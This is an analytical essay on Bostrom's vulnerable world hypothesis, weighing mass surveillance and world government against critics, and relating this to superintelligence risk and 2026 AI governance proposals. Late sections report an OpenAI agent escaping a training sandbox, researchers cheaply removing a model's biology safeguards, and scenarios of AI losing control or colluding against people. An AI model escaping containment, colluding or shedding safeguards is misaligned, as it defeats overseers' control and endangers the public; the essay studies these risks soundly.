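He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published the paper in 2019, this was true only if GDP was measured at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring the world's 7.7 billion or so people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion).

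If inflation since 2019 has not raised the cost of $140 per person, covering today's 8.2 billion people would cost $1.15 trillion, just under 1 per cent of world GDP even at market rates, assuming GDP is about $120 trillion. Purchasing power parity is also a better measure for local wages than for cameras and computer chips, which countries mostly buy at world prices. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of output, so rich countries would have to pay much of the cost. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

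Reliability may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,200 people, tried to follow a recipe for ruin, and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them. About eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen that kills billions. To reduce the expected number of successes to 0.01, the system would have to stop all but one in about 820,000 attempts.

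#### Why build it before the danger appears?

Bostrom thinks it could be too late to build the system if we compromise by waiting until someone finds a real recipe for ruin. The world might have only hours or days between a discovery and its first use, while a reliable system would take many years to build.

International agreements can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and scrapping most of their weapons would have cut the risk and might have saved over $10 trillion. Decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom allows that a greater danger might make countries more willing to cooperate, but he considers this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization".

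Bostrom suggests building the capacity for surveillance in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He says "structured transparency" could reduce that risk by requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system operates and by showing each official only the information a decision requires. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might keep frightened governments from rushing through a worse one in a crisis.

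The argument about timing is persuasive if a sudden danger is likely, but it can't show that one is. The same reasoning would support expensive preparations against any disaster that might come without warning, so people still have to judge how likely this one is.

### How far Bostrom's argument goes

Critics often read Bostrom's argument as a plan, but he does not say that governments should, all things considered, build a system of mass surveillance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objected that Bostrom calls such surveillance necessary only if a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. That reading is a little too narrow, because his summary for policymakers says that a general capacity to deal with inventions that suddenly make mass destruction easy would require worldwide, real-time surveillance.

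He concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen policing and global governance, one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance", and says little about the drawbacks because people already know them well, not because he thinks they are weak.

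The reason also supports only certain powers. Police would need to be able to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and a world authority would need to settle only disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. Neither would need power over ordinary politics or private life, but this limit would be hard to maintain in practice because cameras that can record someone making a bomb can also record people planning a protest.

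### Hanson's response

In a 2018 response on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson criticised Bostrom for not discussing the drawbacks of stronger government. Bostrom had looked for a benefit nobody had noticed, and Hanson thought people should look just as hard for unnoticed drawbacks. Otherwise, the list of reasons in favour will grow simply because more people are adding to it.

He was also sceptical that small groups are becoming more dangerous, and had yet to see a data series showing that trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons using an index of deadliness. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about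 equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

This is a good answer to anyone who says the danger is already rising. Such data would strengthen Nielsen's view, for example, that bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors. But the data can't rule out a sudden change. No one could have predicted the atomic explosions of 1945 from a 1944 graph of the largest explosion anyone had caused.

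Hanson also worried that governments handle extreme scenarios badly, citing the policy world's reaction to extreme ideas about nanotechnology as an example. He concluded that the priority should be to improve governance, so that it brings people more benefits and fewer drawbacks.

In a later essay, *Will World Government Rot?*, he raised another possible drawback, that a world government might decay over time. Software becomes harder to change as programmers add to it, legal systems grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But whole ecosystems and industries with many competing firms keep improving, because failures in one part don't bring down the rest. He doesn't claim to know which group a world government would belong to. If it did decay, a world that relied on it for protection could lose that protection while the dangerous knowledge remained. In *Beware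 Competent World Govt* he decided that he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that works well but has bad values.

### When the government is the catastrophe

*Singleton* describes the central dilemma: a single world government would reduce most large risks, but a stable tyranny with modern surveillance would itself be an existential risk. Tabarrok and the economist Bryan Caplan both think the risk of such a tyranny is a strong reason not to create a world government.

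Tabarrok points out in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that states, not lone fanatics, have come closest to killing 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A world government might have prevented the Mongol conquests, which were wars between states, but it could not so easily have prevented the Cambodian killings, which a government carried out inside its own borders. If a world government killed the same share of its subjects as the Khmer Rouge did, about 1.6 billion people would die.

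Tabarrok argues that even a government that sincerely wanted to prevent ruin would be dangerous. It could do its job only while it stayed in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular minorities for its failures, and block inventions that might create rival centres of wealth. It would also want better weapons and surveillance than anyone else. He therefore expects it to look for black balls deliberately, while preventing others from developing the antidotes.

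A government with the power to solve a problem may not use it, as Tabarrok's example of farm subsidies showed. A subsidy brings large gains to a few people and spreads the cost thinly over everyone else. He thinks this would be worse in a world state, where billions more people would share the cost of each favour and nobody would have much reason to notice. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people unhappy with a world state's policies could not "vote with their feet", since there would be no other country to move to.

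Tabarrok thinks that at least 15 per cent of people might strongly resent such a state, but a government doesn't necessarily kill everyone who resents it. His historical cases show what states have been able to do, but they are weaker evidence of how often a world authority with narrow powers would do the same.

#### Could a tyranny last?

Totalitarian governments have done terrible harm, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked on Econlib (2005) whether this was inevitable or just lucky. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao died. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and this may weaken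 those leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan therefore names two great dangers: political movement towards world government, and technology that helps a regime solve the problem of succession.

In Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating such a government, and that supporters of unification should consider the possibility that "unification itself is the greater threat".

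Caplan's figure is a guess about all the ways such a regime might arise, not the risk from any particular scheme, but it can still illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance of devastation if we carry on as now, and suppose that worldwide surveillance would remove nine-tenths of that risk but add a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is worthwhile only if 0.9*p* is above 5 per cent, so *p* must be above 5.6 per cent. But civilisation could recover from devastation at Bostrom's threshold, and someone who thinks a thousand years of tyranny would be ten times worse would need *p* to be above 56 per cent. If the danger were extinction, most people would consider it worse than tyranny, and a much lower *p* would be enough. These calculations leave out the financial cost of surveillance and the daily loss of privacy.

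One of several replies to Tabarrok and Caplan comes from *Stable totalitarianism*, which ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because a regime would have to complete several unlikely steps, including gaining power over much of the world and then making that power permanent. This is reassuring about today's world but much less so about Bostrom's remedy, because anyone who captured a world government with universal surveillance would find the hardest steps already complete.

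A reader of Caplan's 2005 post argued that a carefully planned world federation would be safer than an empire formed by force, and that the federation's rulers could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for seizing power. Another reader replied that politicians already ignore written constitutions and would do so more readily if nobody could leave.

Huemer's reply is the most troubling because he is a libertarian and would like the critics to be right. He expects technology to keep becoming more powerful, cheaper to use and easy to misuse, until one person can destroy everything. Governments can't restrict each dangerous technology if they can't foresee them all, and he thinks defence usually costs more than attack. He says that during the Cold War the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built missile defences, the United States would build more missiles,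 which was cheaper. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, including officials. Huemer's fourth option is "a better alternative", which he leaves blank and asks readers to fill in. When one reader objected that the state is itself an existential risk, he agreed, but said that still left the problem of how to stop a dangerous individual.

Huemer's argument depends on the claim that attack generally beats defence, and respirators and clean air are at least partial exceptions. But he is right that two dangers can both be real, so the fact that a world state might be catastrophic does not make recipes for ruin any less likely.

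### Surveillance that reveals less

Nielsen dislikes Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are alternatives, but he doesn't want to dismiss it without considering it. He asks whether a surveillance system could detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now, and calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards otherwise.

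He is encouraged by some existing systems. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet serious abuses seem to him surprisingly rare. He also notes that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight, have seldom divided the work among groups with different motives, and have faced no real competition. Designers could change all of this. So far he has described a goal and some promising directions, but not a worked-out system.

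Encrypted screening of DNA orders shows what one part of such a system might look like. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. The companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, but customers may not want to reveal their research to an outside checker, and a public list would help attackers. Cryptography can protect both. In a simple version, the company's computer cuts the order into overlapping stretches of, say, 30 letters, and does the following for each stretch *x*:

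1. It turns *x* into a number-like object, H(x), and disguises it by raising it to a random secret power *r*.
2. It sends the result, H(x)^r, to a separate key server. The server raises this to its own secret power *k* and returns H(x)^(rk), without learning what *x* is.
3. The company's computer reverses the effect of *r*, which leaves H(x)^k.
4. It looks for that code in a database that holds the matching code, H(y)^k, for every dangerous stretch *y*. If it finds one, a person reviews the order.

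This works because the calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising something to a power is easy but working out the power afterwards is impractical. Several servers can each hold part of *k*, so that no single operator can test guesses against the list. SecureDNA, a free system that biologists and cryptographers developed, works roughly this way. Chance matches would be rare, because there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible stretches of 30 letters. Even with a billion of them on the list, a random stretch would match about once in a billion tries. Most false alarms would come from harmless relatives of dangerous organisms.

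Screening DNA orders reveals very little about anyone compared with a freedom tag, and it covers a step that many biological projects require. But it protects only where companies use it, and many countries don't require them to. It detects only the sequences on its list and the variants its designers anticipated, so a new danger could pass. A match doesn't show whether the customer is a vaccine researcher or an attacker, so people still have to review the matches. Screening also wouldn't help if someone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

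The cryptography controls who sees the orders, but it doesn't settle the political question of who writes the list. If the list is secret, customers can't check whether a government has added sequences for commercial or political reasons. To prevent this, independent groups would have to inspect and approve each entry. Nielsen thinks earlier surveillance systems lacked this kind of divided oversight. He is also uneasy that nearly all such proposals, including his own, move power towards the people who build and understand technology.

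### Where the two sides could agree

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biology, these include tracking important materials and equipment, checking customers and laboratory staff, protecting whistleblowers, and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons. American institutions have vetted people who handle dangerous pathogens more closely since the anthrax letters of 2001. Bostrom argues that an attacker can get around such rules by looking for a country with weaker ones, and that the rules control samples of microbes more than the information and tools that increasingly matter.

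Tabarrok opposes world government, but he thinks agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk without creating a global state. He would rather fund protective technologies than ban dangerous ones, because a mistaken ban may block an antidote, while even a mistaken grant usually produces something useful. Bostrom also wants more money for outbreak monitoring and air filters. Hanson's call for better governance is compatible with both views, provided it isn't simply a call for more governance.

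Bostrom and Tabarrok would probably disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone than let anybody buy a machine, and he doubts that amateur projects such as glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risk. Tabarrok's arguments weigh against this, since broad controls restrict protective research as well as dangerous research, and well-connected companies may shape the rules to keep out competitors. Someone who expects recipes for ruin to exist will accept those losses more readily.

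Bostrom and Tabarrok disagree more deeply about the purpose of partial measures. Bostrom warns that these measures cover only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that anyone with real influence over policing or global governance should remember that general protection may require fundamental changes. Tabarrok sees those fundamental changes as the danger, and accepts moderate measures partly because they stop well short of them. Both could therefore support the same law on laboratory security but want the next one to move policy in opposite directions.

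## What each answer implies for the risk from superintelligent AI

Leading AI researchers disagree about whether artificial superintelligence could end humanity, and much of the argument is about who would be in control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, warns of "the existential threat of them taking control". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, says superintelligence "will be under our control". Nielsen quotes both men in *ASI existential risk* and argues that control is not the fundamental issue. If recipes for ruin exist, superintelligence could lead to human extinction even if LeCun is right, because a system under human control might help someone dangerous find one.

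If no recipes for ruin exist, an obedient system is much less dangerous. States might still use it for war or tyranny, but individuals could not use it to find a cheap way to end civilisation. The main remaining existential risk would be an AI that stopped obeying anyone. Such a world might still not be friendly in Nielsen's sense, because an uncontrollable superintelligence could end civilisation even if it was very expensive to build.

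### Power, with or without control

Nielsen agrees with a sceptic who says that Nielsen's real worry is destructive uses of scientific ingenuity, not AI. AI matters to him because it could quickly find recipes for ruin that people would take centuries to find, or would never find. It could also reduce the skill and money needed to use them. A developer with one superintelligent system might soon run a million copies, each a thousand times faster than the original. If the original thought at human speed, the copies would together do a billion years of one person's thinking every year.

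Loss of control is then a special case of a wider danger. An AI with its own goals would threaten people because of what it could do, and a person with an equally capable but obedient AI could do much the same harm. Nielsen still takes loss of control seriously. He expects companies to build systems that pursue goals independently, because such systems are useful and profitable. He also expects people to give machines power over life and death, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

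The usual response to both dangers is alignment, which means making AI do what its developers and users intend and refuse requests that society considers unsafe. Nielsen objects that safeguards on one system don't stop anybody from building another without them. Armed forces may want unrestricted systems, and so may people who think AI should pursue the truth without limits. Others can remove the safeguards from a published model, as one research group did for a few hundred dollars with a model's limits on dangerous biology. Nielsen thinks alignment is inherently unstable because reality stays the same whoever studies it, while the meaning of "safe" depends on what a particular group has agreed.

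In his 2023 notes, Nielsen compares relying on such safeguards to living on soup made by many different cooks, where the recipe has 123 ingredients and getting any one of them slightly wrong makes the soup deadly. If 20 developers could build superintelligence and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing an unsafe version, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 per cent.

Nielsen also argues that alignment hastens the danger. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly learned racial slurs from its users and became a public embarrassment. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model favour the kind they prefer. ChatGPT was polite enough to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and its success brought money and talent into a race towards superintelligence.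 Nielsen compares alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

Paul Christiano, who began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s, discussed in 2023 whether he regretted it. Nielsen admires his honesty but thinks he only partly faced up to how much the work would speed up the development of dangerous systems.

In a postscript from June 2025, Nielsen describes alignment as a useful but subsidiary goal, like arm strength for a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms help, but a swimmer who trains only for arm strength will eventually swim worse. Similarly, people who mistake alignment for the main goal may make the world less safe. He calls this mistake a kind of "AI control fallacy", which confuses having control over superintelligence with being safe from it. He also says that many people working on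 alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

### Which objections succeed

A reader of Nielsen's essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that AI could destroy humanity without inventing anything. Companies might put it in robots much like today's and let it run more and more infrastructure, until the systems colluded to deprive people of basic needs. Nielsen can answer, as his essay does, that the AI itself would be the recipe for ruin. But in the postscript he concedes that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, and so not strictly a recipe, though he expects cheaper ones to follow.

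The reader's objection succeeds against the narrow version of Nielsen's argument. Loss of control is a special case of Bostrom's broad hypothesis, which allows for expensive dangers, and it is a danger whether or not recipes for ruin are possible. Small failures of control have also begun. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent at OpenAI got out of a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. In September the company responded by temporarily halting the training and testing of its strongest models.

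The same reader suggested aligning AI to a broader principle, such as never developing technology that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader argued that people have often foreseen dangers early, as they did with the nuclear chain reaction and mirror life, and that a superintelligence should foresee them even better. That seems right for any system that follows the principle, and such a system could also work on vaccines, detection and secure software. But it would not stop another developer from building a system without the principle, so the objection only partly succeeds. It is strongest if the careful developers are well ahead and use their lead to build defences.

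Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised the case where one superintelligence, called a singleton, comes to dominate everything else. He argued that alignment really is the goal in that case, and I think he is right.

A singleton could prevent anyone from using a recipe for ruin, and everything else would depend on its aims. Nielsen replies that his essay did treat alignment as a goal, but a subsidiary one that the market will supply anyway. He adds that alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely, but has also brought it closer. This reply doesn't answer Byrnes, because companies may supply plenty of the alignment that makes products pleasant but too little of the kind that would keep an all-powerful system benevolent.

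A singleton would also take the world out of the semi-anarchic default condition, but it would carry all the dangers of a world government. Another LessWrong reader favoured a perfectly aligned superintelligence, arguing that defences and slower development only buy time, but admitted that it would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. The reader thought a superintelligence serving one state or corporation was more likely.

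Nielsen is asking what one more person should do. He expects companies to pay for alignment because they want products that behave well, whereas nobody has a similar commercial reason to pay for protection against what other people's AI might discover. The objection that stopping alignment work would not stop development is partly a misunderstanding, because it concerns the whole field rather than one person. One reader described a race with no brakes between American and Chinese companies, in which alignment research is the only organised effort to make the outcome good for people. If everyone who works on alignment resigned, the race would probably continue with less safe systems.

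Nielsen's claim that the market will supply alignment anyway weakens his accusation that ordinary alignment researchers are making extinction more likely. If the market will supply it, a researcher who takes an alignment job adds little to the speed of AI, because the company would have hired somebody else. This weakens the accusation less for people who invented methods the whole industry adopted. Nielsen's advice to work on something neglected still holds, because it requires only that an extra person would do more good elsewhere.

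Whether alignment work does net harm also depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody uses a recipe for ruin if control holds. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). If alignment work halves the first risk and changes nothing else, that chance rises to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). The work would do net harm only if it sped up discovery enough to raise the second risk above 20 per cent. In a world without recipes for ruin, the second risk is zero, so alignment work would be a clear benefit.

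The strongest objection to Nielsen's strategy came from a reader who accepted that control may not determine whether superintelligence is an existential risk, but argued that it does determine how to avoid one. If people can control such systems, companies and countries should coordinate their development. If they can't, the options are much less clear, and include a pause or an attempt to make the systems benevolent from the start. Nielsen's own remedy also depends on control. He admits that work on defences and better governance will rely more and more on AI, and nobody could safely rely on defences designed by a system that might have other aims. Alignment may therefore be necessary for safety in a vulnerable world, though it is not enough.

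*Which Future?* (2026) largely restates Nielsen's earlier position. He divides alignment into a technical part, which changes the AI, and an external part, which makes the world outside it safer. He says technical researchers usually answer him by agreeing that governance and policy matter too. He replies that "the structure of reality is not legislated", and that external alignment has historically been slower, more expensive and less profitable. He also thinks no civilisation can finish the work of alignment, since even AI systems that replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors.

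He does not offer a full programme. His test for people choosing what to work on is whether the work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds governance and defences elsewhere. He cites the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a source of courage, though not as proof. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb, knowing that this would not stop the Allies from building one. He later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped to bring about nuclear treaties. The example supports the advice about neglected work better than the claim that technical work does harm, since the conferences influenced governments partly because many attendees understood the weapons.

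### Whether intelligence is what limits discovery

Sceptics can reject an earlier step in Nielsen's argument, that superintelligence would greatly speed up discovery. If experiments and institutions limit discovery, more intelligence may not speed it up much. Nielsen took this objection seriously in 2023 and named three barriers. Some ideas are hard to find even for a superintelligence, some discoveries need expensive equipment such as a particle accelerator, and some need experiments.

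He argued that experiments are unavoidable where the facts depend on history. Someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power might deduce that DNA was possible, but they would have to look to find out that humans are made with it, because evolution could have gone differently. The same applies to the Earth's climate and to psychology. Where scientists already have an accurate theory that includes the relevant facts, they can sometimes make discoveries just by thinking. For example, people worked out public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly, from existing ideas about computation.

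The results of 2026 fit this division well. In November 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make small discoveries in 2026 and major ones by 2028 (Business Today, *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’*, 2025). Mathematics moved faster. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

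Intelligence was clearly the main barrier to these proofs. Finding them didn't require a laboratory, and a computer could check them without waiting for a journal. Something similar is true of well-defined problems in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and it got the right final answer to 49. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Solving them is still a long way from discovering a new phenomenon, because somebody had already decided what to calculate.

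Mathematics can also be dangerous by itself, as the AI-found weaknesses in cryptography show, but the most plausible recipes for ruin are biological, and the evidence there looks different. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. If ideas now arrive faster than scientists can test them, testing has become the bottleneck. Medicine is slower still. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given its AI-discovered drug for lung scarring to the first patient in a large final-stage trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if things go well.

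Suppose a project needs three years of thinking and seven years of experiments. Instant thinking would shorten it only from ten years to seven. If better theory also cut the number of experiments to a tenth, the project would take about eight months. So the sceptics' premise depends on how many experiments intelligence can replace. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, replaced many by predicting the shapes of proteins from public data, but scientists had spent decades collecting that data in laboratories. Predicting how a new organism would spread among people is much harder, and there is much less data to work from.

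The sceptics are therefore wrong about mathematics but still largely right about biology. This gives people some time but not permanent protection, because a superintelligence in Nielsen's sense could run experiments as well as think about them, and an automated laboratory could work day and night.

Institutions are a weaker safeguard than experiments because they mostly slow the defender rather than the attacker, as clinical trials do in a pandemic.

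### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

Three proposals from November 2026 differ in whether they limit what AI can do or only who controls it. This classification is this report's analysis, not the proposals' own description.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but within such limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond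 our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Limiting what AI systems can do also limits their power, so it would help in a vulnerable world even if every system obeyed. But Altman and Brockman justify the limit as a way to keep AI under control. Constantin reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Someone worried about recipes for ruin would want it to depend on whether the world could defend itself against what an obedient model might discover. Those limits could come at very different levels of ability, because an AI might be easy to monitor and still be able to design something that no country could stop.

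Loosening the limit as people become more capable also makes sense only if the danger is losing control. Nielsen discusses proposals to enhance human intelligence, for example with brain-computer interfaces, so that people could keep up with AI. He thinks this enhancement would probably make recipes for ruin easier to find, because a cleverer person can misuse knowledge too.

OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or parts of words, the perplexity is

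exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If it gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

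Even a perfect measure of one model's intelligence would leave out how many copies a company runs, and for how long. A million copies of a model just below the limit might make more discoveries than a single copy of a model above it. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

On the same day, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the agreement to cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as well (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). A commitment to human control addresses loss of control, and would be worth having whether or not recipes for ruin exist. By itself, it would do little about a person who kept perfect control of an AI and told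 it to find a recipe. Independent checks might help with that if inspectors looked at what a model could do as well as whether it obeyed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation with both kinds of limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would have to assess risks and accept testing by outside evaluators working inside the company, and governments could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

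The power to block training could apply to a model that was dangerous only because of how much it would help its users. The 90-day wait mainly protects human control of AI, by giving people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. If each new model takes six months to build, the wait makes each step about 50% longer. If AI cut the work to one month, each step would take four months instead of one, so the wait would slow development most when it was fastest. But the rule as described covers only building the next model. Customers could use the new one for other research during the wait, and 90 days is long enough to repair a lot of software but not to test a vaccine or equip buildings to clean their air.

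| Proposal | If the danger is losing control | If the danger is the power AI gives people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on ability | Keep AI within what people can monitor | Slow discovery, if the limits are low enough and every developer accepts them |
| Burnham's call for human control | Addresses the danger directly | Does little about people who misuse obedient AI |
| Amodei's plan | Gives people time to test each model before it builds another | Could block models that would be too useful to attackers |
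| Nielsen's external alignment | Helps only indirectly | The main remedy, though slow and expensive |

The two dangers are also reasons for opposite policies on how widely to share AI. OpenAI says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a good argument for having many developers if the main fear is that one company, government or AI will dominate everyone else. But in a world with recipes for ruin, each additional developer might release a system without safeguards. Nielsen argued in 2023 that open-source AI, which anyone can download and change, might distribute power more fairly in the short term but would eventually make things worse, because the underlying problem is too much power in human hands. By 2025 he supported open models at the frontier, though reluctantly and with low confidence, partly because outsiders can test them more thoroughly.
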